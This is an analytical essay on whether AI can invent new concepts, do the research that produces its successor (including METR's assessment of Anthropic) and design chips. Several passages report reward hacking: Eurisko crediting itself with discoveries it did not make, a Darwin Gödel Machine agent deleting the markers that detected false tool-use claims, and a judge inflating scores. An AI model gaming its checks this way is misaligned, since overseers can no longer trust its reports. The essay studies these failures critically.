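In most of these successes, people stated the problem in existing terms and a reliable test for the answer was available. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) argues that reliance on these two conditions is the main limit of current AI. It describes a vocabulary gap, which is the difficulty of forming new concepts instead of recombining old ones, and a verifier gap, which is the difficulty of judging a new concept before anyone can see what it is good for.

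Their example of the vocabulary gap is a model that has never encountered the idea of number and is shown five apples, seven chairs and three people. They say no current system forms the concept of number by itself from such examples and keeps it for later use.

They also give a test of whether a new concept is worth having. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that a system can find within its search budget, and L′(f) the length once it also has the new concept π. If L(π) is the length of the definition, then over a family of tasks the concept should satisfy

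L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f).

A concept must remove more lines from the solutions than its definition adds. Suppose a definition takes 200 lines and shortens each solution from 100 lines to 60. Over 20 tasks, the total falls from 2,000 lines to 1,400. Over four tasks, it rises from 400 to 440, so the concept fails the requirement. Cao and Yang also require that the concept make some tasks solvable within the search budget that weren't before.

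If one reads the two conditions literally, a concept that makes every task in the family possible always passes the first, however clumsy the concept is, because an impossible task counts as infinitely long. The saving therefore has to be measured on tasks that were already possible.

Cao and Yang rank systems by how much they can change on their own. An ordinary chatbot answers within a fixed set of concepts and has no test of its own. AlphaEvolve improves its answers in a loop, but with a fixed verifier. Cao and Yang place systems such as DreamCoder above AlphaEvolve. DreamCoder finds patterns that recur in the programs it writes and turns them into reusable building blocks, but people still supply its tasks and its test of success. A system at the top level would form new concepts in any field and revise its own standards, and Cao and Yang find no clear example of one.

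This argument dates from July, just before the Jacobian counterexample and Astra's results. Those results don't refute it, since people had posed the questions long before. But the claim that the vocabulary is fixed seems too strong for mathematics. A model writing a proof in Lean can introduce its own definitions, and some may turn out to be useful elsewhere. Human inventors also inherit almost all of their concepts. Better evidence for a gap is that nobody has yet pointed to a concept from an AI system that reorganised a field, as entropy reorganised physics. Even concepts from people take years to gain that kind of recognition, so its absence in 2026 is only weak evidence about the newest models.

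The verifier gap has an easy and a hard form. In the easy form, people know what would count as success, but testing for it takes a long time, as with a drug that needs years of trials. In the hard form, no existing test measures what the new idea is good for. For example, people recognized the value of entropy through the theories and machines they later built with it, rather than through its score on an earlier measure of good physics.

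Even ordinary verifiers are hard to get right. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from another of its collections because the checking programs would not reliably recognise correct solutions. A system that invents freely would have to write such tests itself and revise them as its ideas changed.

### The program that put its name on other programs' discoveries

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to build systems that could invent. His Automated Mathematician, or AM, started from simple concepts such as sets, changed small programs that represented them, and used rules of thumb to decide which results were interesting. It arrived at numbers, then at prime numbers, and seemed to be discovering mathematics by itself.

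Lenat later concluded that much of this success came from the programming language, Lisp. AM represented mathematical concepts as short Lisp programs, so a random change to one concept often produced another meaningful concept. Lenat had therefore unintentionally supplied part of AM's inventiveness when he chose how to represent the concepts.

AM's rules of thumb were fixed, and they worked less well as it moved further from the concepts Lenat had written them for. Its successor, Eurisko, could therefore change its rules, including those that determined what was worth pursuing. Each rule had a score for how valuable it had been. Lenat reported that one rule the program had written soon reached nearly the highest possible score. It did this by looking for valuable new conjectures and adding its own name to the list of their discoverers, though it had contributed nothing to them.

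A system that keeps whatever scores well will also keep changes that raise the score without doing the intended work, unless something else removes them. This can happen without any intent to cheat. A possible recent example is an AI record in a contest to train an image classifier quickly. The record remains unofficial, and METR notes that it may exploit the rules instead of training faster in the intended sense.

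People can often prevent this by keeping the test out of the system's reach. In the FrontierMath Erdős test, the model can change anything in its own workspace, but the checking program runs elsewhere. A system that has to improve its own standards can't have this protection for the standards it is changing. Cao and Yang suggest using an easier test in place of the real one and correcting it whenever real results arrive. That should help with drugs and motors, where real results eventually arrive, but much less with a new concept whose uses nobody has thought of.

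### Which parts do machines need?

In Lee's example, an elbow motor wears out every week. To replace it with one that lasts, somebody has to see that the motor is the problem, find a better design, and recognise that it is better. If no known kind of motor will do, somebody also has to think of a new kind.

AI can already do some of the problem-solving that invention requires. The mathematical results show this clearly for problems that can be stated precisely and tested reliably. They don't show that AI can do equally well on motors, which take far longer to test than proofs. Simulating a motor is quicker than testing a real one, but a system that searches for designs using a simulation will exploit the simulation's errors as readily as AlphaEvolve would exploit a badly set penalty.

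Whether AI can choose problems is contested. A program called Graffiti proposed conjectures about graphs from the 1980s onwards, and mathematicians wrote many papers about them. But its users decided which properties it should look at and which conjectures were worth their time. Choosing problems may be easier for a machine that only has to keep itself running than it is in mathematics. A motor that breaks every week is an obvious problem, and the machine only has to detect the failure and trace its cause. Deciding whether to improve the motor, redesign the arm it drives or do without the arm is harder, and no AI system has shown that it can make such choices well without people.

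AI has been shown to recognise value only where people have supplied the measure. Physical machines have an advantage here, because a program can't change the fact that a motor has stopped. The program could still learn to select motors whose sensors fail to report the fault, so somebody or something has to check the sensors. Breakdowns also show only which motor lasts longer, not whether a new material with no present use is worth another ten years of work.

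AI has not yet been shown to form new concepts that people or other machines use widely. Machines could manage without this ability for a while, since they could repair, copy and gradually improve designs that people had left them. They would need it when those designs could not be improved any further, or when a material ran out and no known substitute would work.

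## Can AI do the research that produces its successor?

AI systems should be better suited to AI research than to most other research. Researchers do the work on computers, so it doesn't require robots, and programs can test many of the results within hours. At Anthropic, a leading AI company, AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress since late 2025. But people there still choose what to work on, and nobody has publicly shown an AI system planning and building a better successor by itself.

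### Who makes a new model

Suppose a company wants its next model to be better at finding faults in large programs. The work has roughly five steps, which people and AI systems now share like this:

1. Choosing a direction. Somebody decides that the skill is worth months of work and a large share of the company's chips. People still do this.
2. Designing experiments. A researcher may suspect that the model has had too little practice on long programs, and plan a few small training runs to find out. AI systems help with the ideas and the details, mostly as assistants.
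3. Writing the code. AI does most of this at Anthropic. Its Claude models write a "large majority" of the code in its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).
4. Training the model. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives a reward for good answers. Software does the calculations, while engineers plan the run, watch it and step in when it goes wrong.
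5. Judging the results. A program can count how many faults the new model finds. Researchers decide whether a higher score means a better model or one that has merely learned the test.

An agent can write most of the code without doing most of the research. For example, it can write a training program in ten minutes and then wait two days for somebody to decide whether the experiment is worth running.

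### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most figures about AI's role in AI research come from companies that sell AI. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training computing and headcount, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

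METR compared how fast Anthropic's score on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. It estimates that the score rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so one year at the new rate would bring about as much progress as two years at the old one.

The result surprised METR's team. Improvements usually get harder to find, and progress has depended heavily on more computing power, so a clear acceleration would normally require a remarkable increase in something else. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

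If Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two, these figures roughly imply that AI supplies about 0.8 of the extra unit. Without AI, the company would still make about 1.2 units a year, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what staff had reported a few months before with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.

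METR gave these employee polls very little weight because employees answered without much effort, and a gain for one person doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

METR also asked how much AI does alone, and heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. It concluded that AI was not yet making highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, but it saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. It found no sign of a serious shortage of ideas, computing or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it is not confident about them.

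### How much depends on the doubling?

The estimate changes a good deal with the data and the method.

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
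| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic's figure of 1.7 is lower than METR's 1.9 because METR included newer, unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace, as one could argue from the public models alone. But outsiders can't test the unreleased models, and even METR did not have unrestricted access to them, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

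The estimate of 1.4 has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too fast. If the old rate was 13 points a year instead of 10, for instance, a rise of 19 points is only about 1.5 times as fast. Or Anthropic may do less than its rivals to train its models for standard tests. METR also thinks Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

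A more serious limitation of all the estimates is that the index consists mostly of tasks that a program or a language model can mark. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the speed-up might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own finding that AI progress has sped up since 2024. Choosing a research direction is a very messy task, so the measured doubling applies least clearly to the abilities that AI would need to do research without people.

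METR excluded computing used for training, but this does not address Ball's point that companies now spend far more on running their models. That spending affects what the 80 per cent means. The extra progress may well come from AI, but some of it could depend on Anthropic's rapidly growing spending on computing. If that spending or the supply of chips stopped growing, this part of the acceleration would slow down even if the models kept improving.

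METR might also have underestimated the change. Some growth rates had risen further in the latest data, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in real use. The evidence supports a substantial acceleration much better than it supports 1.9 or any other exact figure.

### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and state whether its findings depended on the removed material, which they did. METR admits that the public must therefore trust its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR's researchers disagreed among themselves.

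Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, as he acknowledged, and outsiders can't tell how many of the cuts were needed for safety.

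Anthropic had described the speed-up more cautiously in August, when it said in its public risk report that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

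The disagreement may come partly from comparing different things. METR's doubling is relative to Anthropic's own past progress, while Anthropic's August statement compared research using AI with research without it. By the rough calculation above, progress could be twice as fast as before even if AI alone sped it up by a factor of only 1.7. The distinction matters less as the figures rise. If progress were three times as fast and AI still accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have sped it up by a factor of about 2.1.

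Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis and explain its position.

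Anthropic can no longer settle this question with a set of test tasks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company's best tests of this kind have saturated, meaning that the models score too high for the tests to distinguish them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure in public models too. Surveys are a poor replacement for such tests. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and a doubtful framing.

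### When Claude leads the work

An average speed-up doesn't show how much of the research AI could carry on without people. Anthropic tried to come closer to measuring this with an index it published in September. The index gives the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work while people supervise. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

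The rise is very fast, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. These models might overrate Claude's contribution, for example because the written record shows every command an agent ran but not the conversation in which two researchers decided what the agent should try. Anthropic could test for this by having people who don't know the models' ratings judge a sample of the projects.

Even if the ratings are accurate, 26 per cent doesn't mean that a quarter of Anthropic's research would continue if everyone left. Claude may lead the work of speeding up a piece of software because a person has decided that the software matters, and somebody has to choose the next job when that work is done. The supervised quarter also depends on results from the other three quarters.

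On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the intern and set the priorities. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

AI agents still need a good deal of human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. Suppose an agent needs no help on half of such tasks, and a project consists of ten of them in a row. If the need for help on one task doesn't depend on the others, the agent will finish the whole project alone about once in 1,000 attempts. The real rate could be higher, because people sometimes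 intervene to save time when the agent would have recovered, or lower, because the calculation leaves out failed tasks.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a complete project. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

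Two projects are a small sample, researchers may be hard to please when somebody else answers their question, and newer models might do better. Still, the result fits METR's account well. The agents could carry out a plan, but experts did not accept their output as good research. A company that replaced its researchers with such agents would get plenty of working code but would not know which findings to build on.

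### A program that edits its own code

Some researchers have built small systems in which AI chooses the changes to itself. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never available for useful software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

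It starts with a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. The loop then works like this:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours agents that score well and have few descendants so far.
2. A language model examines the agent's failures on programming tasks and suggests a change, such as a better way to edit files.
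3. The agent makes that change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code properly, it joins the archive with its score.

Low-scoring agents can stay in the archive because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. An agent that becomes better at editing programs should also become better at improving itself, because it improves itself by editing its own program.

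After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on a set of real software faults and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on a second set of programming tasks. Among other improvements, agents gained more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The full system did better than a version in which the agent that made the changes stayed the same.

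The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the program around its language model but does not change the model's weights. People supplied the tasks, the scoring, and the rules for choosing which versions of the program to modify and which new ones to keep. A better program can help the same model get much more done, but at some point the model's own ability sets the limit, and going further requires a new model.

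One experiment also ran into the same problem Lenat had with Eurisko. The researchers wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool, so they added markers to the log to detect this. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. The researchers noticed because they had kept a record of every change, but a system running without people would have kept that agent as its best.

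Such a loop can also change the model's weights, as in A-Evolve-Training, though people set the goal and the test there too. Because the model itself changes, A-Evolve-Training is in one respect closer to producing a successor than the Darwin Gödel Machine is.

### Better products and better improvers

Many other systems claim to improve themselves, and the claims don't all mean the same thing. A higher score shows that the final agent is better than the first one. It doesn't show that the loop would work a second time, or that the agent has become better at making improvements. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, separated five claims and asked what evidence each would need:

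- The final system is better: it must do better on tasks that nobody used to select changes, and the marker must not share the errors of the one that guided the changes.
- The gains add up: the system must improve from round to round on a fixed set of such tasks.
- The process is repeatable: the whole loop must produce gains in at least two independent runs.
- The improver has become better: an early and a late version must each try to improve the same starting system on the same budget, and the late one must produce the better successor.
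- The gains compound: the advantage of later improvers must itself keep growing, over repeated comparisons.

Fresh tasks are needed partly because the version of an agent that scores best may just have been lucky. Suppose 80 versions are all exactly as good as the original, which solves half of all tasks in the long run. If each version is tested on its own random set of 100 tasks, the best score will be about 62 per cent. A researcher who reported that score would seem to have improved the agent by 12 points, but on new tasks the same version would be expected to solve only half.

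Chen and colleagues then read 114 studies, 90 of which described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Among those 90 studies, about 90 per cent tested the product, at least loosely, outside the development tasks, but only 60 per cent used tasks that had played no part in selection, and only 22 per cent tested the results of two or more complete runs. In a random sample that people coded independently, the last two figures were 45 and 14 per cent.

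The evidence is weakest for the claim that matters most for recursion, that a system has become better at making improvements. Of the 90 studies, 26 claimed to have produced a better improver, and 23 of those made some relevant comparison, usually with a favourable result. Only four compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with equal budgets. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed improver is useful, but it doesn't isolate the improver's effect, because the improvers in the two runs are soon modifying different agents.

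Missing evidence doesn't show that the claims are false. A single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine takes about two weeks and costs roughly $22,000, which helps explain why researchers seldom repeat one. But some failures are clear. Chen and colleagues cite a system whose own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task it was supposed to learn.

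The same distinction applies to METR's findings. The rise in Anthropic's index shows that its models are getting better faster, but not that newer models are better at improving models. To test that, the company could give two equal teams the same model to improve and the same number of chips, let one team use the newest Claude and the other last year's, and compare the models they produced. METR instead compared one company in two periods, during which the staff, methods and budget all changed. Its figure of 80 per cent is an informed guess about what such an experiment would find.

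A September 2026 paper by researchers in China tries to place these systems on a scale that ends with "the last AI built by humans". According to Live Science, the scale runs from Level 1, where people lead most of the development, to Level 5. At higher levels, systems find their own weaknesses and decide how to fix them, and eventually they improve the way they improve themselves. The researchers accept that people would probably have to check that successive gains were real, and that the process would be pointless if developing and testing the next system cost more than it was worth.

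The scale is useful for describing who does what, but a system can rank high on it without being very capable. The Darwin Gödel Machine already improves some of the skills it uses to change itself, yet it can't train a language model. Anthropic's research process is much more powerful but would presumably rank lower, because humans still lead most of it. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, doubts that there will ever be an obvious last model built by humans, because the paper describes a gradual handover. That seems right, since companies are handing over coding first, then parts of experiments, and may leave some decisions with people long after machines could make them.

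### Adequacy without parity

Cotra's thresholds of adequacy and parity are a stricter way to judge how far the handover has gone. METR's estimates give a rough idea of what parity would require. If AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration, one can calculate what share of the present pace people could sustain without it, and machines working alone would have to exceed that share.

| Present pace, compared with the earlier rate | Pace without AI | Share of the present pace that people would keep |
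|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 82% |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 60% |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 47% |

On METR's central figures, Anthropic's agents would reach parity if they could maintain more than 60 per cent of the company's current progress after all the people stopped work. The table somewhat overstates what people could do without AI, since they have grown used to it and would take time to return to their old methods. Even so, AI research has very probably not reached parity. METR found nothing close to the performance the agents would need. They were not yet making major contributions to the main stages of training by themselves, and the agents in the Kirgis test could not produce results that the experts accepted.

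Adequacy is harder to rule out, because any progress above zero counts. If Anthropic's staff left and its chips kept running, agents could probably keep making its software faster for a while, since the company already has tests for speed. That would be adequacy in a very weak sense. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Google's AlphaEvolve both show that AI can find improvements when tests are in place. But the tests would gradually become too easy or stop measuring anything useful, as Anthropic's own have begun to do, and the agents would need to replace them. They would also have to decide which improvements justified a full training run, and a few bad choices could waste months of computing.

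If people stopped doing AI research and left it to machines, I think progress would slow sharply and probably stop within months, although nobody has tried it. A company could test this fairly cheaply on a small scale. It could give a group of agents a copy of one research team's code and data and an equivalent set of chips, keep people out for three months, and then compare the agents' best model with the one they started from.

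## Can AI design and make its own hardware?

AI systems that took over AI research would still run on chips that people make. AI agents can now turn a short description into a detailed design for a fairly small chip, and companies have started using AI to help design large ones. But the factories that make chips rely on thousands of people to maintain them and on machines and materials from many countries. Nobody has shown an AI system running such a factory without those workers.

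### From a specification to a layout

Chip designers work in roughly four stages:

1. Specification. Engineers decide what the chip should do, how fast it should run, and how much power and space it may use.
2. Logic. They describe the circuit's behaviour at each tick of its clock, in a hardware language such as Verilog.
3. Verification. They test this description in simulation, and sometimes prove parts of it mathematically.
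4. Layout. Software converts the description into logic gates and arranges the gates and wires so that signals arrive on time. The result is a file of shapes. The factory uses it to make masks, which are the stencils for printing the circuit with light.

Designing a custom chip takes roughly two years and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Reuters' *Architect Labs raises $24 million to take on Broadcom, Marvell custom chip* (2026). A set of masks for one of the newest manufacturing processes costs more than $30 million, and a serious mistake can mean buying another set. Designers therefore work hard to find faults before tape-out, when the company sends the design file to the factory.

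Much of this work was automatic long before language models. Nobody places billions of transistors by hand.

### AlphaChip and its critics

Google's AlphaChip, the first AI system to become well known for chip design, did one part of the layout. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their colleagues described it in the journal *Nature* in 2021. A chip contains some large blocks, mostly memory, whose positions affect everything around them. AlphaChip placed these blocks on a grid one at a time, and another program then filled in the small cells. The finished arrangement got a score of roughly this form:

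R = −W − λC − γD

Here W is the estimated length of the wires, C measures how crowded they are, D measures how densely the cells are packed, and λ and γ are the weights given to C and D. AlphaChip trained on blocks from earlier chips and learned to place new ones so that R was high. The team reported that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts, who needed months.

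Critics doubted that AlphaChip beat older software. In 2023 a group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, published a comparison in which AlphaChip's method generally did worse than a commercial tool. It also did worse than simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that tries random changes and mostly keeps the good ones. AlphaChip's developers replied that Kahng's group had not trained the method on earlier chips first and had used far less computing power. *Nature* investigated the original AlphaChip paper and let it stand, with an addendum, in 2024. Google says it has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its own AI chips, but outsiders can't check how much they helped because those designs are secret.

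Although the dispute over AlphaChip is bitter, it doesn't matter much to the question of whether machines need people, because most of the methods AlphaChip was compared with were also programs. Whichever method is better, software can place the blocks, but people had already decided what the chip was for and which blocks it should have.

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* credits the paper with inspiring research on other stages of chip design, from logic to timing. Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to create a loop in which AI designs better chips and the chips train better AI. Investors valued the company at $4 billion by January 2026, when it had fewer than ten employees. According to Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, critics say self-improving AI of this kind works only for narrow tasks so far.

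### Whole chips from a page of instructions

In 2026 several groups tried to have AI handle all the stages after the specification. The start-up Verkor built Design Conductor, a team of AI agents that use ordinary chip-design software. Tom's Hardware reported that it turned a 219-word specification into a layout for a simple processor in 12 hours. The processor followed RISC-V, a public standard for which many free designs exist, and some engineers suspected that the underlying models had been trained on such designs. The layout used ASAP7, a set of design rules that researchers invented to imitate a modern manufacturing process. No factory uses those rules, so no factory could have made the chip from that layout.

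For its next test, Verkor chose TurboQuant, a way of compressing the data that a language model stores about the text it has already processed. As far as the company knew, no one had published a hardware design for it. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes giving a newer version of the system Google's TurboQuant paper, some existing software and about a page of instructions. In 80 hours the agents chose an architecture, wrote and tested the logic, and fitted the design to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture. The agents also found that the approximation in their circuit for calculating exponentials was too inaccurate, and replaced it with a better one.

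People at Verkor still made important decisions. They specified the FPGA, the clock speed and the numerical precision, and told the agents to leave out all error handling. The team had few servers, so it could test the design with every layer of a language model only on very short texts. Krishna and colleagues found that the agents sometimes aimed for an unrealistic clock speed and that human review had become the main bottleneck.

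The best-known claim of this kind concerns Redwood, a chip for running AI models in robots and drones. *Redwood* (2026) reports that two human architects at the start-up Architect Labs wrote a specification, and the company's AI system then produced the logic, tests, formal proofs and software for the chip in under two weeks. When the specification changed, the system could recheck the design and install the new version in less than 48 hours.

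The word "deployed" in the paper's title means running on an FPGA. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, explains that in August Redwood existed only on an FPGA, running at 250 MHz. The company claims Redwood is 1.75 times as fast as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano and uses 47 per cent less power. That claim compares measurements of the Nvidia chip with an estimate of how Redwood would perform if Samsung manufactured it. The estimate may be good, since the engineers based it on measurements from the FPGA, but no Redwood silicon existed to confirm it. Nvidia had also just announced a faster successor to the Orin Nano.

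According to the paper, a language model running on Redwood helped design the next version of Redwood. This is weak recursion in Ball's sense, because people chose the project and other companies made the FPGA.

One AI-written design did go to a factory. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, describes directing five AI agents in his evenings and weekends, using ordinary consumer subscriptions. In five weeks they produced a compiler, some system software and a small RISC-V processor, and he submitted the processor to Tiny Tapeout, a service that puts many people's small designs on a shared chip. No human wrote any of the logic. The agents proved many of their claims in Lean, and Hickey never reviewed a proof. He told the agents what he wanted, checked that the statements they had proved meant what he thought they meant, and reserved irreversible steps, such as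 submitting the design, for humans.

Hickey has worked on machine-checked proof for much of his career, so few other people could have directed the agents as well. His processor is also tiny, at about a quarter of a square millimetre, while a large AI chip covers several hundred. A tape-out shows only that a design has gone to the factory, not that the chip works.

AI had a smaller part in a project that has produced working chips. In June OpenAI (2026) unveiled Jalapeño, a chip it developed with the chip company Broadcom to run language models. Samples were already running AI models in the laboratory at the intended speed and power. The two companies went from first design to tape-out in nine months, which OpenAI believes is a record for a chip of this class. OpenAI's models sped up "parts of the design and optimization process", but the company doesn't say which parts or by how much. Broadcom's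 engineers turned the design into something a factory could make, and a third company, Celestica, worked on the boards and racks.

AI has thus produced nearly complete designs for small or unmanufactured chips, and it has helped with a large chip that has been manufactured. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) finds that researchers have hardly tested these methods on the kind of chip that AI itself needs, although Google's AlphaEvolve did simplify an arithmetic circuit in one. Language models are also still weak at layout. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 353 layout tasks and found that they understood the ideas much better than they could carry them out with real design tools.

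### Knowing that the design is right

Writing a design faster helps only if somebody can establish that it is correct. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks an assistant to speed up a circuit. The new version passes the old tests, but it may behave differently when the chip resets or have moved the slowest signal path elsewhere. An instruction to "preserve throughput" could mean one transfer every clock cycle, or a certain average when data arrives in bursts. An AI system could pick the wrong meaning and then write tests that confirm its choice.

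Redwood's tests reached 95 per cent coverage for every block. Coverage is the share of a design, or of a list of situations prepared in advance, that the tests have exercised. Even 100 per cent coverage can't show how the chip behaves in a situation that nobody put on the list.

Human designers often get this wrong too. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which the first version of the chip worked as intended in only 14 per cent of projects, and 75 per cent of projects were behind schedule. A company that sells design tools sponsored the survey, and the figures are self-reported. The results still suggest that checking is hard even for experienced teams, and that a machine doesn't have to be perfect to match them.

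Faster design also doesn't shorten manufacturing. Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design and six months to make and test. If AI cuts the design to two weeks, the total falls from 24 months to about six and a half, which is 3.7 times as fast. A fault that needs new silicon adds another six months. An AI system improving its own hardware would then spend most of each cycle waiting for chips to be made and tested.

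### Inside a chip factory

Lee was right about the routine work, at least for moving and processing wafers. An advanced fab already has few people near the wafers. Vehicles on overhead rails carry them from machine to machine in sealed boxes, and software decides where each box goes next. A leading-edge chip goes through more than a thousand steps in about three months.

Chip factories, or fabs, need staff mainly because machines drift, wear out and break. Technicians clean the chambers where gases etch the wafers, replace worn parts, and run test wafers before a machine returns to service. Process engineers adjust temperatures, gas flows and timings. Yield engineers trace defects back to the step that caused them, which may have happened weeks earlier. Other crews look after the purified water, the gases and the air filters, and the machines' manufacturers station their own engineers at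 the fab. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, expected its first three fabs in Arizona to employ about 6,000 people.

A fab with nearly the right settings at every step may still produce mostly scrap. If each of 1,000 steps spoils one chip in 1,000, only about 37 per cent of the chips survive to the end, compared with about 90 per cent if each step spoils one in 10,000.

The fab also depends on suppliers that are very hard to replace. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. In each machine, a laser hits tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second to produce the light. Extremely smooth mirrors from the German firm Zeiss direct that light onto the wafer. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive coatings. All these firms have suppliers of their own. Even if robots replaced every technician in a fab,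 the fab would still stop when it ran out of coatings.

### If every chip worker vanished

Lee imagined that chip workers had vanished and guessed that restarting the fabs might take decades. TSMC faced a much milder shortage of skilled workers in Arizona. In 2023 it postponed production at its first fab there by a year because it couldn't find enough people skilled enough to install the equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help.

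A better comparison may be Fogbank, a secret material in American nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it around 1990, later needed more, and found that few records and few experienced workers were left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process, but the product was wrong. After years of work, they discovered that their cleaner ingredients lacked an impurity the old process had depended on. The original workers had never known the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have written it down. The case supports Lee's point about missing knowledge, although the engineers recovered it in years rather than decades.

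Cotra gave two replies to the thought experiment when she discussed it with Lee. The first was that the knowledge wouldn't be lost with the workers, because companies would already have trained AI systems on their tasks. Companies profit from automating a skilled Taiwanese technician's work, especially while chips are scarce.

This is convincing for common problems that leave a record, such as a drifting temperature and the setting that corrects it. It is less convincing for rare faults, because a fault that occurs once in five years provides little training data, and automating its repair saves hardly any money. But a fab can have many kinds of rare fault. If it has 1,000, and each occurs once in five years, one of them happens about every two days.

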